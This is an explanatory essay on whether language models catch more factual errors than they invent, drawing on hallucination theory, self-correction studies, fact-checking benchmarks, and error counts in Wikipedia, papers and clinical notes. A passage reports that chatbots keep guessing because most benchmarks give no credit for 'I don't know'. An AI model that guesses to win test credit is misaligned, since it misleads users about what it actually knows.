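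Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. For a simple example, suppose a base model has perfectly learned 80% of the birthdays it will be asked about and learned nothing about the other 20%, so it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for those. Every question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold for accepting an answer is 1/364.

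For the birthdays it knows, the model gives the right date a probability of 1 and every other date 0, so it classifies them all correctly. For the others, each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so the test counts every date as rejected. That is the correct verdict on the wrong dates but not on the right one. Since right dates make up half the items, the model misclassifies half of 20%, or 10%, of the test. The accepted dates have a total probability of 80% both in the model and in the training distribution, so *δ* is 0. The theorem then gives

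$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\times 0.10-\frac{1}{364}-0\approx 19.7\%$$

The model's real error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

The factor of 2 makes it look as if models must state falsehoods twice as often as they misjudge them. But half the test items are valid and half are errors, so the misclassification rate is 1 minus the balanced accuracy. Rearranging the formula gives

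$$\text{share of valid outputs}\;\le\;\text{corrected judging score}+\frac{|V|}{|E|}+\delta$$

The factor of 2 is therefore equivalent to the correction for guessing. In the birthday example, the model's balanced accuracy is 90%, its corrected score is 80%, and it states 80% of the birthdays correctly. The theorem allows the corrected score for judging to be higher than the score for stating, but it doesn't predict that it will be. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, a related theorem gives a factor of 2(1 − 1/*C*), where *C* is the number of choices. With two choices the factor is 1, because guessing then helps as much in answering as in judging.

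Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model can't have learned by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data, a method based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem gives a weaker bound for smaller training sets. If 20% of the examples appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

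A language model can satisfy the bound without hallucinating. One that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates its training text so badly that *δ* is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess largely because tests reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer, and penalising wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose 9 points for a wrong answer and earn 1 for a right one.

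The theorem also doesn't show how well a chatbot checks facts. A chatbot's reply to "Is this true?" may not match the probability it gives to the statement, and the false claims that people ask about are usually more plausible than random ones. GPT 5.4 mini stated 30% of the facts correctly, but its corrected judging score was only 26%. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the researchers asked it to judge deliberately close alternatives. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so good judging does not guarantee good answers.

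### When the false answers are the model's own

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models gain almost no accuracy on factual questions by filtering their own answers. Each model answers every question 128 times and rates each answer, and the researchers discard the answers it rates poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set.

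They tried this with base models on 3,610 trivia-style questions from Natural Questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered correctly 41.5% of the time, and filtering added only 0.3 points. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 29.1% and gained 0.8 points. With a different rule for discarding answers, the accuracy of both models fell slightly. On small Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 25.8%.

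Song and colleagues attribute the difference to what a checker needs to know. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku, but nothing in a proposed birth date shows whether it is right. A model that never learned the date has no more information when judging an answer than when giving one.

Davidson and colleagues reply that models may have seen the facts in these questions often enough for the two abilities to converge. An accuracy of 41.5% seems low for facts seen that often, but the explanation could still be true if Qwen had learned some of them thoroughly and the rest hardly at all, with few in between.

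A better explanation may be that the two papers measure different things. Suppose a model always gives the same right answer to 40 of 100 questions and the same wrong answer to the other 60. Even a perfect judge couldn't raise the model's accuracy by filtering its answers, because the model never answers those 60 questions correctly. Song and colleagues would report a gap of zero, while Davidson and colleagues' test would give the judge a perfect score. Qwen's answers presumably varied more than this over 128 attempts, so a good judge should have improved its accuracy somewhat. The result is therefore still evidence that Qwen judged its own answers poorly.

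The source of the false answers matters too. Davidson and colleagues altered the real-world facts at random, whereas the models in Song and colleagues' study had to reject their own errors, which they had just rated likely enough to write. Checking someone else's article doesn't exactly match either test, but the writer's mistakes may be quite unlike the checker's own.

Errors also get harder to spot as the model writing the text improves. When Song and colleagues used one model to write and another to judge, filtering helped more when the judge was stronger, but less when the writer was stronger. Guan and colleagues found that FLAN-T5 was worse at checking text from the larger models. A checker that improves may therefore not catch a larger share of errors if the models it checks are improving too.

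In some tasks, models are better at producing than at judging. Davidson and colleagues cite *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), by West and colleagues, as documenting such cases. They argue that the paper concerns a different kind of task from recalling facts, and they leave open why models are sometimes better at producing. But the corrected figures for GPT 5.4 mini and nano suggest that models can also be better at recalling facts than at judging them, at least when the false answers are close to the truth.

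### One man's biography

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus tested both abilities on facts about himself. He asked 33 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. Thirteen models made no false statements. Others invented awards, research groups and university posts, and Grok 4 made nine false statements.

He then had five models look for the known false statements in all the biographies. The model that was best at this had invented four facts about him, while the worst had invented none.

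| Judge | False facts in its own biography of him | Precision of flags | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 65% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 72% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4 | 99% | 88% |

The number of false facts is a poor measure of how reliably a model writes, because it comes from one reply about one person and isn't adjusted for length. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no false statements. The longest, from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and contained at least ten false statements. Qwen3-235B avoided errors by not writing a biography, replying instead that no widely recognised person of that name existed.

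The judges also had a much easier task than a real fact-checker. Monperrus gave them a list of the false statements he had already found, so they only had to check the text for those statements. He points out that such judges can't detect an error that is missing from the list. Gemini 3 Pro could be right about nearly everything it flagged without any prior information about him, much as FLAN-T5 could judge a claim by reading the right passage.

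## Why the balance changes with the task

The same model can look better at catching errors in one study and better at inventing them in another, partly because it has access to different information, such as the list Monperrus gave his judges. The results also depend on whose errors the model reads and whether it checks its own answers before giving them.

### Unequal access to evidence

To measure how much of a checker's apparent advantage comes from web search, researchers would have to test writing and checking on the same facts, each with and without search. No published study seems to have done this, but separate studies have varied the writer's access to search and the checker's. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the writer in Fan and colleagues' test, web search roughly halved its average hallucination rate.

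In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o judge 697 claims, 532 of them false, from news stories it had written itself. It judged each claim once from memory and once with up to five Google results, and it could decline to give a verdict. The percentages below are based on their published counts.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected (catch rate) | 39% | 72% |
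| False claims accepted | 5% | 13% |
| False claims without a verdict | 56% | 16% |
| True claims accepted | 87% | 68% |
| True claims rejected (false-alarm rate) | 2% | 15% |
| True claims without a verdict | 11% | 18% |

Search nearly doubled the catch rate but made false alarms six times as common. Precision fell only from 98% to 94%, because three-quarters of the claims were false. In a text where 2% of claims are false, the same rates would give a precision of about 25% without search and 9% with it. The 25% figure is very rough because it is based on four false alarms.

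Yao and colleagues attributed 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts made with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. When a search found nothing, GPT-4o still reached the right verdict about half the time. The researchers suspect that the empty results led it to guess that the claim was false. That guess is usually right when most claims are false, but it would produce many false alarms in an accurate article on an obscure subject.

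Researchers can also make the evidence too easy to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates mistakes in finding evidence from mistakes in controlling the search and judging the results. It tests checkers on small collections of documents that annotators selected and on full collections such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Evidence was harder to find in the full collections, and no search method was consistently best. A high score on selected documents is therefore better evidence of a model's judgement than of how well it would check a claim on the open web.

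### Whose error it is

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that models often failed to improve their answers by reviewing them and sometimes made them worse. The drop in GPT-4's maths score that Reitich analyses comes from this paper. A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no earlier study in which models had corrected themselves using only their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

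These failures may occur because the model doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but doesn't question what it has already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two explanations by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the wrong answer was that 1 + 1 makes 3. The model corrected this when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting it when it appeared as the model's own answer.

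Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. The average blind spot for 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

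Tsui attributes this to training. The example answers that developers use to train chatbots are usually polished and rarely include a correction halfway through. Reasoning models, which learn from texts full of phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", had a small or even negative blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3%. But every item in the test contained an error, so we can't tell how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer.

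In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions of the test, they also repeated the wrong step as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the wrong step in none of 30 maths problems when the step appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 26 of 30 when it was also in memory. Across nine models and three kinds of task, explicit corrections increased significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

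Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the label was not the only change. When Chen and colleagues tested this with one model, part of the increase came from setting the claim apart, for example with brackets, and part from the label. The models' final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A right answer may be enough for someone who wants a maths problem solved, but a fact-checker has to point out the error.

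The blind spot probably matters less for factual errors than for arithmetic, because a model can redo a sum but can't work out a date it never learned. Tsui also collected real factual errors from two small models and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of 130 errors and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76. Tsui treats these figures as the minimum share of errors the models knew enough to catch. They may have known enough to catch some of the others, but missing knowledge is the more obvious explanation for most of the misses.

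The news stories provide another test, in which GPT-4o and GLM-4 each judged claims from their own stories and from the other's. The researchers had asked for 92 stories, each containing something false. One prompt asked for a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who had died, rejoining the Lakers. Yao and colleagues observe that both models gave more wrong verdicts on claims from their own stories. That count excludes the far more common cases in which a model gave no verdict. The catch rates without search show a different pattern.

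| Checker | False claims in GPT-4o's stories | False claims in GLM-4's stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 58% |
| GLM-4 | 28% | 47% |

Whether a model had written the errors itself had no effect on the share it caught, once we allow for two differences. Both models caught about 19 percentage points more of the errors in GLM-4's stories than in GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o caught about 11 points more than GLM-4 on both sets. GPT-4o therefore caught a smaller share of its own errors than of GLM-4's, which could be mistaken for a blind spot, while GLM-4 caught a larger share of its own. The models did accept 39 of their own false claims as true and only 16 of each other's, out of 1,069 in each case, which is a weak sign of favouritism.

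The models saw each claim separately, described as an extract from a news report, so nothing identified it as their own work. The result fits Tsui's finding that models correct errors more readily when the text comes from outside. *Cross-Context Review* recommends having a model review its work in a fresh session for the same reason. However, the researchers had asked for most of these falsehoods. GPT-4o could write a story about Bryant's return on request and still have the information needed to reject it, whereas a model that makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge does not have that information.

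Judging whole stories rather than individual claims also made a large difference. GPT-4o correctly rejected 36 of its own 47 stories (77%), but only 39% of the false claims in them. One absurd premise is enough to reject a story, but the other false details still have to be checked one by one.

### Signals from inside the model

As a model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. These probabilities, and the patterns of activity inside its network, can show how uncertain the model is. Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Methods based on these signals can look for errors without searching for evidence.

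*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 such methods with four that look for evidence in Wikipedia. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answered 500 questions from each of six sets, and each method had to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A larger model labelled the answers using the correct ones as a reference, and human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of its labels.

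Neither approach won consistently. On Llama's answers, the best method using internal signals had the higher AUROC on four of the six sets, and the best evidence-based method had the higher AUROC on the other two. On Qwen's answers, each approach won three. Internal signals also had more chances to win by luck, because their best score came from 13 methods and the best evidence-based score came from four. Individual methods were inconsistent too. On a set of questions about people and other subjects, one method that reads the model's internal activity scored 0.80 on Llama's answers but 0.56, not far above chance, on Qwen's.

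The two approaches tended to fail on different answers. When one method was wrong, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type. The best combined method beat the best single method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen's answers to trivia questions, word probabilities alone scored 0.70, a checker with evidence scored 0.81, and the two together scored 0.86.

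Su and colleagues give examples of how each approach fails. One evidence-based checker rejected the true statement that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in a film about the Grinch, because its search found no passage about her. Checks based on a model's internal signals cause false alarms when the model could express the same fact in many ways, because uncertainty about the wording looks like uncertainty about the fact.

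Internal signals help only to reduce invention, because they arise as the model writes. A model checking a Wikipedia article has no record of how uncertain the article's author was. A developer could therefore use these signals to lower a model's invention rate without improving its ability to catch errors in anyone else's text.

### Checking while writing

Better checking can also lower the invention rate directly, if the model checks its answer before giving it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small models to do this using a method called VeriFY. The model drafts an answer, then asks itself a related question and answers that. It then answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in its context. If the two answers to the original question are inconsistent, the model declines to answer.

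Training a model this way requires examples in which the first draft is false, and the model could learn the falsehoods along with the method. The researchers therefore kept the false drafts in the examples but did not train the model to reproduce them. A larger model wrote the related questions for the training examples, but after training, the small model wrote its own.

According to the paper's abstract, VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3%. The paper's main results on trivia questions suggest a larger effect, as wrong answers fell by 32% to 76% across eight models when the training excluded false drafts. The table shows results per 100 questions for one of these models, Gemma-2-9B. It includes knowledge probing, an older method that trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

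| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 10% |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 12% |

VeriFY removed 12 wrong answers but also lost 2.3 right ones. If the model had declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have removed only 3 wrong answers and lost about 11 right ones. Knowledge probing left slightly fewer errors among the answers given, but it lost nearly 13 right answers.

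The improvement was smaller on questions from other sources. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts, the share of Gemma's answers that were wrong fell from 56% to 46%. The researchers estimate that the model also declined 18% of the questions it could have answered. The training examples also had to suit the model. When Gemma learned from examples produced by a Qwen model, it declined only 1.5% of the trivia questions. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently.

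VeriFY shows that a model's catch rate and invention rate are linked. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and removes 60 of the false ones before anyone sees the text. Its invention rate falls from 10% to about 4%. If it then reviews the finished text, it may catch hardly any of the remaining 40 errors, because its first check already removed the ones it can find. An evaluator would record a poor catch rate, even though the model's checking had more than halved its errors. The same model might still catch 60% of the errors in someone else's text.

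### Wikipedia

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes what happened when newcomers used chatbots to write articles. The organisation trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students. It used Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, to check the 3,078 new articles produced in its programmes since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing those articles.

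Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for information it did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education points out that such a sentence may still be true, so the figures don't measure how many claims were false. If a model wrote these sentences, they still count as invented errors under the narrow definition, which includes unsupported claims.

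The sample may make chatbots look worse than they are. Pangram flags text that reads as if a model wrote it, so it may have missed articles whose authors had rewritten and checked the chatbot's work. The review also didn't run the same checks on a similar group of human-written articles, some of which would presumably have failed too.

404 Media describes similar errors in translations, which should be safer because the model is given the original article. The translations came from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, for example, cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 gained paragraphs based on unrelated sources. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found errors in a spot check of the first few translations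 on a list, so it's less likely that bad examples were deliberately selected, but the check doesn't provide an error rate.

The association now requires translators to have a second model compare each translation with the original. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, says early findings suggest this is "highly effective" at detecting possible problems, but he gives no figures. Counts of the errors the first model added and the second caught would be unusually useful because both would come from the same articles.

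The existing figures for Wikipedia don't show whether language models are better at catching errors or at inventing them. Bayer looked for errors with one recent model that had web access, and an experienced editor checked everything it flagged. The figures on AI-written articles come from beginners using various chatbots over several years, and they count articles rather than individual errors. Still, Bayer made 35 corrections in a month of daily checks, and a single AI-written article with 35 unsupported sentences would contain as many problems, though not necessarily as many falsehoods.

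### Scientific papers

Invented references are the easiest model-made errors to count in scientific papers, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. At least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, also had invented references, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses 100 of these references.

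About 1% of the NeurIPS papers were therefore affected, but the share of references was much smaller. If each paper cited 50 works, 100 invented references would be about 0.04% of the total. Neither percentage measures how often models invent references, because nobody knows how many of the references came from models or how many invented ones the authors removed before publication.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a sharp rise in invented references in computing education research. At one conference, the count went from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, although the 17 came from only seven publications. More authors may have used models, or fewer may have checked the results, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse.

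The researchers manually examined 464 suspicious references from the field's conferences and journals to confirm these 30. Automatic tools would also raise many false alarms. By the formula for precision, if only 0.04% of references were faulty, even the best tool on the HALLMARK benchmark would raise at least 100 for each faulty reference it caught.

The figures for science do not show whether models catch more errors than they invent. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* found about four real mistakes per paper, judging by its measured precision, while about one NeurIPS paper in 100 had a known invented reference. But the first figure covers many kinds of mistake, most of them minor, and the second covers only one kind. Models may also have added false claims to the text of these papers, and nobody has counted those. A fair comparison would need counts of the same kinds of error, both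 caught and invented, and a record of which passages models wrote.

### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use language models to turn a recorded consultation into a written note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from such notes and judged 1.47% of them to be hallucinated. The models also left out 3.45% of the information, but omissions don't count towards the invention rate.

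*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models catch errors in 3,848 clinical texts, 488 of them notes from American hospitals. Some of the texts contain an error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, which the model has to find and correct. The best models did fairly well, but the doctors who took the same test did better.

The 1.47% is a share of generated sentences, while MEDEC measures how well a model judges whether a text contains an error and finds the sentence it is in. More importantly, the two studies concern different errors. A model can find a MEDEC error with medical knowledge, because the wrong diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms in the text. But if a model adds a cough that the patient never mentioned, the note may still make medical sense, and a checker would need the recording or transcript to find the mistake. Even a perfect score on MEDEC would not show that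 a model could catch the errors that models add to notes, so these results can't be used to rank the two abilities either.
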